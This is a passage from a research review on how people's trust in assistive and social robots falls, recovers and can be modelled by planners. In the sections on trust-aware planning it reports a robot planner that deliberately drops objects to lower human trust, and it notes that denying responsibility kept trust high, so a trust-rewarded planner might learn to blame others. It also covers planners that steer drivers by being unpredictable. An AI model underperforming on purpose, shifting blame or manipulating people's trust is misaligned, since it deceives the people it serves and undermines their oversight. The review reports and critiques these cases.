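Before the students worked with the robot, their average trust was 65.3 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the delivery task, it rose to 76.5 after the success, fell to 57.0 after the failure and rose to 65.6 after the apology, recovering 44% of the loss. In the counting task, trust fell from 74.2 to 54.1 after the failure and rose to 61.8 after the apology, recovering 38% of the loss.

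There was no group without an apology, so we can't tell how much the apology contributed. Some of the recovery could have come from the pause, or from students cooling down. Trust recovered on average, but among the five students with the most negative attitudes to robots, it fell further after the apology in the delivery task. Some of them said they would have preferred immediate action. Five people is a small sample, but people like them might be the ones a home robot most needs to win back.

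The students' willingness to continue may matter more than their ratings. The share who said they would give the robot another chance at a similar task was 90% after one failure and 63% after two.

Success alone can also restore confidence. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, participants bet two dollars on either the robot or a coin toss, and said how confident they were in the bet. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot). This behavioural measure involves real money, but it captures perceived reliability, which is narrower than trust.

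The score fell by an average of 3.40 points when the robot fumbled the bottle and 2.46 points when it froze. The score barely changed when the robot threw away a reusable flask instead, and 42% of viewers thought it had done the job. The statistical evidence for a difference between types of failure was weak, but it makes sense that people worry less about a mistake they do not recognise. A home robot may therefore lose less trust by suggesting the wrong stretching exercise than by freezing mid-sentence, even though the wrong exercise could do more harm.

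After the first video, everyone watched two successes, with no apology or explanation. By then, 95% were betting on the robot with at least moderate confidence. Some damage remained: people who had seen an outright failure averaged 3.88, compared with 4.58 for those whose first video had ended in success. Two successes are far fewer than the sixteen in the invented case, so the gains in a Beta model have to be estimated from data on the particular robot and the kind of mistake. Viewers of a short video may also forgive more easily than someone who has taken the wrong tablet.

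A robot can also lose trust by refusing to help. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting computer game for about 20 minutes with a simulated robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined to help with a fire. Half the players read only that it was busy, while the rest read that it first had to help someone leave the building. In both groups, the robot became available again after 30 seconds.

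| Average trust, from 1 to 10 | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |
| Without one | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial loss of trust, but trust then recovered almost completely, while the other group regained only about half of what it had lost. In the Beta model, this looks more like a larger s for the successes that followed the refusal than a smaller f for the refusal itself. A model that only gave explained failures a smaller f would not capture the delay in the explanation's effect.

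Players also completed a longer trust questionnaire before and after the game, which showed almost no sign of a benefit from the explanation. Scores fell by 5.8 points out of 100 with the explanation and by 6.4 without it. Webb and colleagues stress that only the second fall was statistically significant, but the two differ by just 0.6 points. The explanation clearly affected players' answers to a quick question during play, but its effect on their considered opinion of the robot is much less certain.

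For care homes, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend that the robot explain faults clearly and recover by switching to a large-screen prompt, or by trying again and then offering to hand over to a human contact. This seems a better default than an apology alone, because someone who has been told the wrong time to take a pill first needs to know the right time.

### Beyond a single session

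Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, followed six blind people who walked through a museum with a suitcase-shaped guide robot once a week for three weeks. Most of this robot's help is physical, but the researchers studied a social task. When people or objects blocked the way, participants could speak up themselves or press a button to have the robot ask people to move or help. The table shows the share of these interactions that each person left to the robot.

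| Participant | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0% | 57% | 13% |
| P2 | 83% | 88% | 93% |
| P3 | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| P4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| P5 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| P6 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The average across the six rose from 48% to 77% and then stayed there. P5 said that he had come to trust the robot more, but other reasons for using the robot had little to do with trust. Several participants found that its voice carried better than their own in a noisy room. P4 disliked calling out to strangers and was glad to leave it to the robot from the first day. P1 preferred to speak for himself, but turned to the robot in the second week because the museum was so loud that people did not hear him.

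Participants' ratings of the robot's competence and of the discomfort it caused showed no clear trend. A planner that measured trust by delegation would have estimated that P1's trust rose sharply and then fell sharply within two weeks, although it was mostly the noise that had changed. It needs to record the circumstances of each choice to delegate or not, along with the choice itself.

Three weekly visits are also very different from living with a robot for three weeks. Participants walked with the robot for about an hour at each visit and had a short refresher course before the second and third.

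Trust fell in the home study most relevant to this report. In *Say what you want, I'm not listening!*, González, Geiskkovitch and Young (2023) lent a small humanoid robot to 14 adults aged 66 to 88 who lived alone. Each person kept it for 48 hours. When the person touched its head, the robot asked a general question about their life, waited until they finished talking, then asked another. It did not understand the answers, and the researchers told participants so. Participants had a median of seven conversations with the robot, lasting three and a half minutes on average.

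In the closing interviews, most participants were positive, and nine of the 14 described some benefit from talking things through. On the questionnaires, however, their trust in advice from robots had fallen by an average of 1 point on a six-point scale. They were also less inclined to use a robot for a long time and felt more discomfort, although their anxiety about robots had eased.

The robot gave no advice, so bad advice cannot explain the drop. González and colleagues suggest that participants, none of whom had used a robot before, began with expectations from the media and then lowered them to a more realistic level. They add that people may be more polite in an interview than on a questionnaire. Both explanations are reasonable, but the study had no control group, so it cannot rule out chance or the effect of answering the same questions twice.

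If trust fell because expectations became more realistic, the fall was a good thing. A planner designed to maximize trust would still try to reverse it, perhaps by making the robot seem more capable than it is. The Beta model also handles lowered expectations poorly, because it would have to record them as failures even though the robot mostly did what it was supposed to do.

### From the laboratory to the home

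People trust a robot less after it fails them, and later successes restore at least part of that trust. Both patterns appear with drones, a legged robot and a teammate in a computer game, so they are unlikely to depend on one machine. The direction of these effects probably carries over from a single session to a home.

The speed at which trust changes in these experiments may not carry over to daily use. A laboratory session packs many events into an hour, whereas a reminder robot may produce one or two a day, with nights, visitors and bad moods in between. None of these experiments shows whether an apology still helps days later. Naderi and colleagues found that trust among their youngest participants, aged 18 to 24, fell again after a short pause for reflection.

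The students in that experiment averaged 27 years old, so the results may not apply to older adults. The ten who were over 30 gained less trust after a success than the younger students but still lost a good deal after a failure. If this caution increases with age, a robot using estimates from students would overestimate how quickly an 80-year-old's trust recovers after a failure. Ten people are too few to settle this, and a cutoff of 30 is too low to show how older adults respond.

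Trust recovery in the laboratory is close to a best case, most importantly because the experiment ensures that people see or use the robot again after it fails. Violette and colleagues' viewers saw two successes because the researchers showed them, and the firefighting players had to use the robot for some of the fires. At home, a woman whose trust has dropped to 0.57 will regain it only if she leaves the robot on, listens to it and notices that it is right. If she ignores it or puts it in a cupboard, she sees no more successes and her trust stays where it is. Over a third of Naderi and colleagues' students would not have given their robot another task after two failures.

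Based on these results, a designer could still reasonably start with a failure gain several times the success gain, treating both as very uncertain and revising them for each household as evidence comes in. The early weeks need particular care because a single mistake does the most harm while a and b are still small.

### Competence and care

So far we have treated trust as a single number, but people can trust a robot in different ways. Psychologists distinguish between cognitive and affective trust. Cognitive trust is the belief that someone is competent and reliable. Affective trust is a feeling of closeness to someone and the belief that they care about one's wellbeing. People can believe that a robot cares about them even if it doesn't. Closeness can also turn into attachment, which matters most when the robot is taken away.

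*Understanding The Development of Human Trust in Social Robots* (Ning, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, measured both kinds of trust in 40 people aged 21 to 35. The participants talked about personal concerns with Navel, a social robot with a childlike face. In each of three rounds, they drew a card from a tarot-like deck and discussed its meaning with the robot for four to five minutes. For half of them, Navel was warm and expressive and remembered the previous rounds. For the others, it was neutral and treated every round as the first.

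Affective trust rose from 4.51 after the first round to 4.86 after the third, while cognitive trust barely changed, from 4.36 to 4.48. The warm version of the robot scored clearly higher on affective trust (5.07 against 4.36), but its lead on cognitive trust (4.63 against 4.30) could be due to chance. Ning concludes that cognitive trust forms early and affective trust develops more slowly, as theories of trust between people predict.

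That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. All three rounds took place in one visit of 30 to 45 minutes, so "slowly" here means over about half an hour. Ning took no measurement before the first round, so the early formation of cognitive trust is an inference. Cognitive trust may also have stayed flat because the robot did the same thing three times and gave people nothing new to judge. If the robot had got a tablet wrong in the second round, the curve would presumably have looked very different.

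Naderi and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence for a distinction between liking a robot and trusting it to do its job, because it includes failures. After the robot apologized in the delivery task, students' ratings of its warmth and communication rose to the high 70s, higher than at the start, but their ratings of its competence and consistency recovered only to the low 60s.

People who live and work in elder care also seem to want more than competence from a robot. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), an interview study, trust required both competence and responsibility. Residents also linked trust to the confidentiality of what they told the robot. A robot that gives every medication reminder on time but repeats private remarks to the family would break that confidentiality, and counting correct reminders would not reveal the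 problem.

The two kinds of trust tend to move together, which is a reason not to model them as separate variables. In Ning's study their correlation was 0.60 with the warm robot and 0.54 with the neutral one, so each accounts for roughly a third of the variation in the other. Every hidden variable also needs data, and a robot that gets one short rating a week would struggle to estimate two kinds of trust for a single person.

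For a robot that only gives reminders, one variable for trust in its competence is probably enough. A companion that also chats and comforts should have a second for goodwill, because its actions affect the two differently. A robot that records a single trust score and learns that apologies raise the score may apologise for every wrong reminder. It would gain goodwill each time, but the user would become no more confident about her medication and no safer in following the robot's advice. With separate variables, the planner could learn that an apology helps the relationship but only correct reminders restore confidence in them. Nobody has yet shown over weeks in a home that the two kinds of trust lead to different behaviour, so a designer who includes both variables should be ready to merge them if the second does not improve predictions.

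## Planning with trust as a hidden variable

A robot can plan around a person's trust without observing it directly. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues built such a planner in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, first presenting it in 2018 and extending it in 2020. Their robot is an arm that clears a table with a person, so it helps through physical work rather than conversation. Later planners use a good deal of their model, which they call a trust-POMDP.

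### Clearing a table

The table holds three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The arm reaches for one object at a time. The person sees which object it is going for, and either lets it continue or steps in and moves the object by hand. The team earns these rewards:

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
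| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

If dropped, a sealed bottle stays intact, a can spills fish, and a glass breaks. The state consists of the objects still on the table, which the robot can see, and the person's trust, a whole number from 1 to 7 that is hidden from the robot.

To plan, the robot needs to know how a person's trust changes and how it affects their decision to step in. Chen and colleagues learned both from an online experiment. They recruited 231 people and kept the data from 222, excluding those who failed an attention check or left gaps in their answers. Participants watched videos of the arm, chose whether to step in, and rated their trust at the start and after every object. Each rating was the average of their answers to four questions, such as how far they could count on the robot to do its job. The robot always succeeded in one round of data collection and often failed in the other.

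The model of how trust changes is a straight line plus noise:

new trust = α × old trust + β + random noise

The values of α and β and the size of the noise depend on what just happened, such as a success with a bottle or a failure with the glass. In the data, successes raised trust and failures lowered it, and failures lowered it more when it had been high. Trust stayed level or fell slightly when the person stepped in, which makes sense because they never found out whether the robot would have succeeded. In this model, a mistake at a given level of trust has the same effect after a hundred successes as after two, whereas trust in the Beta model becomes more stable with experience.

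The model of stepping in has two stages:

b = S(γ × trust + η)

P(person lets the robot continue) = S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure)

Here b is the person's belief that the robot will succeed with this object, and γ and η are numbers fitted separately for each object. The function S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. For the glass, the sum inside the second S is 3b − 9(1 − b), or 12b − 9. This is positive only if the person thinks the robot has more than a 75% chance of success. The formula gives these chances that the person will let the robot continue:

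| Object | Person gives the robot a 50% chance | Person gives it a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 62% | 71% |
| Can | 27% | 80% |
| Glass | 5% | 86% |

Confidence in the robot makes little difference for the bottle and a huge difference for the glass. (The bottle figure never rises above 73%, even for someone with complete confidence, because the formula treats a choice with little at stake as close to a coin toss.)

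Including trust improved the fit only slightly, even though it at least doubled the number of fitted parameters. The log-likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts the choices people made, rose from −156.40 to −153.37. The better argument for including trust comes from the results of a robot planning with it.

### Why the bottles come first

Suppose someone starts out thinking the robot has a 50% chance of handling the glass successfully. If the robot reaches for it at once, the person will almost certainly step in, and the expected reward is about 0.05 × 3, or 0.14. If four successes first raise that belief to 90%, the expected reward is about 0.86 × 3, or 2.6. The discount factor is 0.99, so leaving the glass until last reduces its value by only 4%.

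Moving the bottles is the best way to build that trust, since people let the robot move them even when they doubt it. In Chen and colleagues' sample run, the robot moved the three bottles, then the can, then the glass.

The robot's policy comes from SARSOP, a program that concentrates on the beliefs the robot could reach under a good policy and works out the best action for each in advance. It can handle about 100,000 states, enough for roughly nine objects on the table. During the task, the robot updates its belief about the person's trust from what it sees, including whether the person steps in. In the tests, participants still filled in the trust questionnaire, but the robot did not use their answers.

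The comparison robot, which the researchers call "myopic", also maximised total reward, but its model treated a person's confidence in the robot as fixed. It therefore had no reason to wait and took the glass first, then the can, then the bottles. Because both robots maximised total reward, the experiment tests the value of adding a hidden state rather than a longer horizon.

In the online test, again through videos, 101 people worked with the trust-planning robot and 100 with the comparison robot. People working with the trust-planning robot intervened 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In the laboratory, with a real arm and ten people in each group, nobody intervened for the can and interventions for the glass fell by 71%. All three percentages are relative reductions. Team reward was significantly higher in both tests. The effect was larger in the laboratory,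 but groups of ten give only a rough idea of its size.

Average trust rose similarly with both robots, but the trust-planning robot did better because it waited until trust had risen before attempting the risky objects. The arm never failed in these tests, so every intervention was unnecessary. These conditions favor a planner that leads people to intervene less often.

In the same data, early successes raised trust more than late ones. When Chen and colleagues built this into the model, the robot moved the can second instead of fourth, taking a slightly greater risk early to gain trust sooner.

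### Failing on purpose

In the extended version, the researchers gave the robot a 90% chance of dropping the glass. Letting it try is then worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 on average, compared with 0 if the person steps in. The team does better if the person does not trust the robot with the glass, so the planner had the robot reach for the glass first, while trust was still low.

They then allowed the robot to fail deliberately and cut the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3. Under the new policy, the robot reached for the can first to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person stepped in, trust was already low enough, and the robot soon went for the glass. If the person let it continue, the robot dropped the bottles on purpose and left the glass until last, when the person was more likely to step in. Dropping three bottles loses 0.9 points, far less than breaking the glass would.

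This happened only in simulation, where the planner averaged −1.33 points over 10,000 runs, compared with −1.67 for one designed to maximise trust. The difference is small, but it supports the conclusion that the highest trust does not always give the best result. Nobody has shown that real people would draw the intended lesson from a dropped bottle, and some might stop using the robot altogether.

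The arm in this study could not speak. Chen and colleagues argue that a warning might not be enough anyway, since after thousands of trouble-free miles, drivers may ignore Tesla's advice to keep their hands on the wheel. Their concern is reasonable, but they did not compare warnings with deliberate failures. A socially assistive robot that is unsure about a dose can say so and ask the person to check the label, which seems a much better first step than deliberately getting something else wrong. The section on choosing a goal covers whether a robot should steer people's trust at all.

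A robot can also keep trust too high. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimated how people move between low and high trust in a robot that delivers medicine. After a successful delivery, high trust always stayed high, and low trust became high 21% of the time, so regaining high trust would take about five successes on average. After a failure, a long explanation was most likely to raise low trust, but denying responsibility was more effective at keeping high trust high. A planner rewarded for trust alone could therefore learn to blame someone else for the robot's mistakes.

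### A supervisor who may not be watching

Someone at home often does not watch a robot at all, unlike people at a table, who see everything the arm does. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2021) models this. A simulated robot navigates a map to run errands such as fetching coffee, and a human supervisor decides each time whether to watch. The supervisor's map differs from the robot's, so the robot can either follow the route the supervisor expects or take a more efficient one that looks wrong to the supervisor.

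Trust has four levels. In the tested version, taking the expected route raises trust by one level. Taking the more efficient route lowers trust by one level if the supervisor is watching. If the supervisor isn't watching, it raises trust by one level, because the supervisor learns only that the robot finished the job. The robot's policy was to take the expected route at the two lower levels of trust and the more efficient one at the two higher levels.

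In the study, the estimated chance that people would watch fell as trust rose, from 72% at the lowest level of trust to 64%, 52% and then 23% at the highest. Under the model, the more efficient route would therefore lose trust about half the time at the third level, but less than a quarter of the time at the highest.

In the experiment, 79 people, nearly all of them students, supervised the robot for ten rounds. They could watch it or earn extra points by labelling images, with a penalty if the robot failed. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust in the last round averaged 0.74 with the planner, 0.55 when the robot chose routes at random, and 0.39 when it always took the more efficient route.

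The average total cost was 156 with the planner and 3,170 when the robot always took the expected route. Most of this difference comes from the map in one of the four tasks, where the expected route had a cost of 500 and the alternative had a cost of 19. In the other three tasks, the routes differed by at most 9 points.

Participants in this study filled in a trust questionnaire after every round, and the robot chose its next route from their answers, so trust was not hidden. Zahedi and Sreedharan name planning with hidden trust as the next step. They also assume that the robot's map is correct, so the robot does no harm when nobody is watching. A reminder robot with an out-of-date prescription would break this assumption, and the more its user trusted it, the less likely she would be to notice. The researchers suggest giving unobserved failures a small probability and a heavy penalty, so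 that the planner stops short of building complete trust. Robots that handle medication should be required to plan this way.

### Learning a state that nobody measured

Asking people about their trust after every event is hard to sustain at home. In *Strategic Shaping of Human Prosociality*, Zahedi, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoided such questions by learning a hidden state from behaviour alone. That state was a person's willingness to help, not their trust, but the method could work for trust too.

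The data came from 540 people who played a five-round online game beside a simulated robot. Both collected tokens, and in each round one of them became trapped in a room until the other came to the rescue. When the person was trapped, the robot either helped or carried on collecting tokens. When the robot was trapped, it either flashed its room to attract attention or stayed silent. The odds that a person would rescue the robot were about ten times higher if the robot was one that helped. Flashing had no clear effect on those odds.

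The researchers fitted the model by expectation maximisation. This method starts with guessed probabilities, uses them to estimate each person's hidden state in each round, recalculates the probabilities from those estimates, and repeats. A model with four levels of willingness fitted better than models with two, three or five.

They then compared the resulting policy with four others over nine rounds, using 100 new people, 20 for each policy. Teams with the planning robot collected about 13 more tokens per round than teams whose robot never helped or signalled. The planning robot beat a robot that looked one step ahead by about 6 tokens and a tit-for-tat robot by about 5, but a robot that always helped and always signalled did just as well. People rescued the planning robot 8 percentage points more often than the robot that always helped, but this difference could be due to chance.

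Zahedi and colleagues point out that the planner used fewer penalized actions than the robot that always helped, and the token count does not include those penalties. Whether this difference matters depends on numbers the designers chose. In their reward, helping subtracts 15 points, and having a person at the highest level of willingness adds about 41 points per round. Raising one parameter from 0.06 to 0.09 increases that to 358. Any hidden-state planner should have to beat a fixed rule like "always help", because the rule needs no model of the person and is much easier to check.

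### Influence that wears off

Over longer periods, people learn how a robot behaves and change how they respond. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues measured this in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, using a simulated self-driving car that tried to make human drivers slow down or yield. Forty-five people took part online, and ten used a steering wheel and pedals in a laboratory. Each person met the car 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car's influence was clearly weaker by the last encounters. Online participants yielded less often, and laboratory drivers made more progress along the road. The only exception was the online roundabout, where people had rarely yielded from the start.

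The car used a fixed model of the driver, in which the same move always gets the same response. The researchers replaced this with a model that has two hidden levels. One is how the person currently behaves, for example whether they drive defensively. The other is the rule by which that behaviour changes, such as "slow down if the car cuts in". After several encounters, the rule itself may change to "speed up before it can cut in", and the planner accounts for this.

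In tests of the approach, 11 people repeatedly crossed paths with a drone and 20 drove alongside a simulated car. The approach kept its influence better than the older method did across 25 crossings with the drone and 30 encounters in each driving setting. But it did so partly by being hard to predict. The drone switched at random between giving way early and late. Drivers rated the new car as less predictable than the older versions and said they had to adjust their own behaviour more.

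*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner designed to limit that drawback. Its self-driving car also tracks two hidden quantities: how the other driver is currently trading speed against safety, which changes quickly, and how likely that driver thinks the car is to give way, which changes slowly. The planner can favour influence, by keeping the driver unsure whether the car will yield, or transparency, by making clear what the car will do. An adaptive version switches to influence when fewer than 60% of the car's recent merges have succeeded or when the driver seems to expect it to yield.

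Thirty people drove a simulated car through 20 merges with each version and rated it from 1 to 7. The table gives the median ratings.

| Version | Trust | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | 5 | 5 |
| Adaptive | 3 | 4 |
| Influence only | 2 | 2 |

Drivers increasingly took advantage of the transparent car. The adaptive car held them back about as well as the influence-only car and scored significantly higher on trust. But its trust rating was still poor, at 3 out of 7, and participants felt significantly less comfortable with it than with the transparent car.

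These cars compete with people for space, which gives drivers a reason to resist them. A care robot usually has the same goal as its user, so its influence may not fade for the same reason. The two-level model could still be useful for a care robot, because a reminder that works in the first week may get a reflexive "yes, yes" by the sixth. Making the robot unpredictable seems a bad remedy, particularly for someone with dementia who depends on routine.

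### What the planners take for granted

| Planner | What it tracks | Evidence it uses | Main tests with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Trust | Whether the person steps in | 201 online, 20 with a robot arm |
| Zahedi and Sreedharan | Trust | A questionnaire every round | 79, simulated robot |
| Zahedi and colleagues | Willingness to help | Whether the person rescues the robot | 100, online game |
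| Sagheb and colleagues | Behaviour and the rule behind it | How the person moves | 11 with a drone, 20 with a simulated car |
| Mun and colleagues | Driving strategy and belief about the car | How the person drives | 30, simulated car |

All five planners use a task reward that the designers specified in advance. Such a reward is easy to write for handling a wine glass, but much harder for a robot that should get someone to take their tablets without becoming a nuisance or weakening their habit of taking them.

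The table-clearing robot also gets feedback on every reach, and the cars observe the driver continuously. A reminder robot would learn much more slowly because it has only one or two events a day.

Each planner deals with one person and assumes that some description of how people change stays fixed. Sagheb and colleagues come closest to dropping this assumption, since their model lets a person's rule for responding change, but the planner still needs a model of how such rules change. Even that model may not stay accurate for a frail person over several months.

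### When nobody answers

At the table, a person doing nothing is a sign of trust, because they are watching and choose to let the robot continue. After a reminder at home, silence could mean that the woman is ignoring the robot, is asleep, has gone out, or has already taken her tablet.

When the person cannot respond in a round, Zahedi and colleagues' robot skips the observation and updates its belief using only the usual effect of its own action. This works because the game signals when no response is possible, but a home robot has to infer this.

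An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the robot is 80% sure the woman's trust is high. If she hears a reminder, she ignores it 20% of the time when her trust is high and 60% of the time when it is low. The table shows the robot's belief in high trust after silent mornings, assuming her trust does not change.

| What the robot assumes about silence | After one morning | After five |
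|---|---|---|
| She heard and ignored it | 57% | 2% |
| There is a 50% chance that she did not hear | 75% | 49% |
| It carries no information | 80% | 80% |

Under the first assumption, the robot estimates with near certainty that she distrusts it, when she may have been staying with her sister. Under the last, it would never detect that she has stopped listening. The middle assumption is the most sensible, although it also changes the estimate too much if all five silences have the same cause. A sensor that detects whether she is in the room would help more than a better planner.

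Sensors might also detect interest when nobody speaks. *Modeling Engagement in Long-Term, In-Home Socially Assistive Robot Interventions* (2020) examined whether machine learning could estimate engagement from sensor data. The data came from children with autism who played maths games with an assistive robot at home for a month.

A robot that stops talking to a user because it believes her trust is low also stops learning whether that belief is correct. The table-clearing robot dealt with a similar problem by reaching for the can. A home robot might ask an easy, low-stakes question, such as whether she would like the radio on.

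### Illness and mood as rival explanations

A person who stops responding may be ill, tired or sad for reasons unrelated to the robot. Suppose the robot considers three explanations, with made-up starting probabilities: all is well (85%), she has lost trust in the robot (10%), or she is ill (5%). She ignores 20% of reminders when all is well and 60% when she has lost trust or is ill. She then ignores three in a row.

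| Explanation | At the start | After three ignored reminders | If she also skips her morning coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| All is well | 85% | 17% | 7% |
| Lost trust | 10% | 55% | 23% |
| Ill | 5% | 28% | 70% |

Lost trust starts out twice as likely as illness and is still twice as likely after three ignored reminders. The ratio would be the same after thirty, because she would ignore reminders equally often under either explanation. The last column adds a different kind of evidence, a missed coffee. If she skips her coffee on 60% of mornings when ill but only 10% otherwise, missing it once makes illness the most likely explanation.

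If she has lost trust, the robot should probably prompt less, but if she is ill, it should check on her or contact someone. A planner with trust as its only hidden variable would tend to make the robot prompt less even when she is ill and needs help.

Assistive systems have modeled health-related hidden states for years, but usually over periods of minutes. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey, describes a handwashing assistant that tracks the user's mental state and the stage of the task, and can call a caregiver. *Relational Approach to Knowledge Engineering for POMDP-based Assistance Systems* (2012) reports trials of COACH, a camera-based system that prompts people through the same task. Someone played the part of an older adult with dementia in those trials, so they show that the system can follow the steps but don't show whether it can judge a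 real patient's state.

*A Simulated Experiment to Explore Robotic Dialogue Strategies for People with Dementia* (2021) models a situation closer to the unanswered reminder. Its simulated users reply to a robot's questions according to their cognitive ability and engagement, so a missed answer could mean that the question was too hard or that the person was not interested. The robot learned to ask easier questions when engagement fell. This may be a good response to both causes, but a robot will often have to tell them apart.

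*Personalizing User Engagement Dynamics in a Non-Verbal Communication Game for Cerebral Palsy* (2021) used data from people who practised gestures with a socially assistive robot to build models of its users. In those models, a robot that misjudged engagement performed worse than one that chose its actions at random. A care robot therefore needs a cautious default when its evidence is ambiguous, such as one gentle follow-up and then a message to a relative.

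How long a change in behavior lasts also provides some evidence of its cause. A bad mood often lifts by the next day, an infection may last a week, and lost trust can persist until something repairs it. A planner can use these differences if it models how quickly each hidden variable typically changes. Dementia is harder to include because it progresses over months and may also change how the person reacts to prompts, so the model will gradually become wrong. The survey describes one possible remedy, a planner that can ask a human for the true state, with a penalty for each request. For a home robot, this could mean asking a daughter or nurse once a week how the woman has been.

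### Several people in the home

A planner that distinguishes seven levels of trust needs seven trust states for one person, 49 for a couple, and 343 for a couple with a regular carer. Tracking other variables, such as illness and who is at home, multiplies these numbers further. Sagheb and colleagues identify this growth as a practical obstacle to extending their method to several people.

*Think Before You Comfort* (2026) describes a conversational agent that leads group cognitive stimulation sessions for older adults. A single hidden state covers the participants' emotions, engagement and thinking, and the agent uses the conversation so far as a stand-in for it. This suits a session in which everyone is present and talking, but the transcript would leave out much of what matters in a household where people come and go.

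The robot also has to work out who caused the events it observes. If a woman takes her tablet just after a reminder, she may be responding to the reminder or to a call from her son. A visiting grandchild may switch the robot off to watch television. If the planner treats every such event as evidence of the woman's trust, its estimate will rise and fall even when her trust hasn't changed.

Trust can even change without any event the robot could detect. A husband may tell his wife that the robot got his appointment wrong, and she may then doubt the reminders it gives her. A workable first design would keep a separate trust estimate for each person in the home, update it only when the robot can tell who responded, and let it become less certain between responses.

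## Prompts, fatigue and finding which earlier action caused a later effect

People can trust a robot and still grow tired of it. They may respond less each week even to a reminder that is right every morning. To plan around this, a robot needs to estimate how quickly people tire, how quickly they recover, and which of its many remarks caused the change.

### Novelty and engagement

Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCafé in the Open*, review earlier long-term studies of robots and report that engagement drops or changes as the novelty fades, and that people revise their ideas of what the robot is for. They add that most studies in public places pool many users, and few follow the same people over time. Pooling can hide a decline in engagement. In a care home, for example, the number of daily conversations could stay level because new residents try the robot while earlier ones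 ignore it.

Their own robot, which was not assistive, made coffee in a university building and took 148 orders from 108 customers over 12 days. They had planned to recognise returning customers by email address, but this was unreliable, so they identified people from video afterwards. A robot needs to recognise returning customers to learn how each person's interest changes.

Engagement does not always fall. In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025) asked 26 university students to do daily exercises at home for two weeks. The exercises were based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and revise unhelpful thoughts. Fourteen students worked with Blossom, a small crocheted robot that spoke and moved its head, and twelve with a text chatbot. The language model GPT-3.5 led the exercises in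 both groups. Trained students then read the transcripts and judged whether each reply showed active engagement and whether it revealed much about the participant's opinions and feelings.

| Share of replies | Robot, first day | Robot, last day | Chatbot, first day | Chatbot, last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actively engaged (mean) | 84% | 90% | 79% | 69% |
| Actively engaged (median) | 93% | 100% | 89% | 85% |
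| Revealing opinions and feelings (mean) | 27% | 42% | 20% | 12% |

The difference in trend between the two groups was statistically significant for both measures. However, the chatbot group's median fell by only 4 points, so much of the drop in its mean probably came from a few students who lost interest. The analysis compares only the first and last days, and it measures how engaged students were in a session, not how often they chose to have one once the exercises became optional after the first eight days. Two weeks may also be too short for the novelty of a robot to wear off.

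The same exercises from the same language model produced opposite trends on two devices, so a designer can't assume that people tire of a robot at the same rate as a chatbot or a phone app. The methods for estimating that rate transfer more easily.

### Messages that wear out

The most developed of these methods come from mobile health, in which phone apps, often paired with a wristband, send people health prompts. These systems are not robots, and most of the results below come from simulations of app users.

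Many apps treat the choice of message as a bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a program repeatedly picks one of several actions, sees the result, and gradually learns which works best. The standard version assumes that each action always works equally well on average. Mintz, Aswani and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, dropped that assumption. In their model each type of message has its own state x, which can be thought of as its freshness:

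new x = Ax + Bu + K

Here u is 1 if the app sends that message and 0 otherwise. A sets how much of the current freshness carries over, K is the recovery at each step, and B is negative, so sending the message reduces freshness. The model keeps x within fixed limits, here 0 and 1.

In one simulated test, A = 0.6, B = −1 and K = 0.5. A single use lowers x for a completely fresh message from 1 to 0.1, and the message's chance of working falls from 69% to 56%. If the app then doesn't use the message, x rises to 0.56, 0.84 and 1 over the next three steps, and the chance of working recovers with it.

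The program learns how effective each message is for the person and how fresh it was at the start. It then sends the message with the highest plausible benefit at that moment, which also leads it to try messages it knows little about. The designers have to supply A, B and K, the rates of wear and recovery.

Mintz and colleagues tested their method on simulated people based on a five-month trial of a phone app for adults at risk of type 2 diabetes. The app could send five kinds of message, such as facts about health or social support. Over 1,000 simulated days, their method produced about 1,000 more steps a day than the next best method. This is a large gain, but the real trial sent everyone the same message on the same day, which makes the effect of a message hard to separate from that of the weather or the day of the week. The simulation has the same problem because it is based on that trial.

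The method is also myopic. It accounts for a message going stale, but it never saves a fresh one for a day when the person will need it more. Each message also has its own state, so sending a joke lets the exercise reminder recover. That suits someone who is bored with one message, but not someone who finds every extra prompt a burden.

### Planning over an engagement state

Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, use one state for the whole person instead. They call it engagement, meaning the person's capacity to go along with the treatment:

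new x = ax + bu + cd + noise

Here u is 1 if the app makes a recommendation, and d is 1 if the person follows it. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how long engagement persists. The number b is the effect of receiving a recommendation, and c is the further effect of following it, which may be tiring or help to form a habit. The chance that the person follows a recommendation is S(x + m), where S is the function that turned numbers into probabilities in the table-clearing model, and m is higher for recommendations that are easier to follow.

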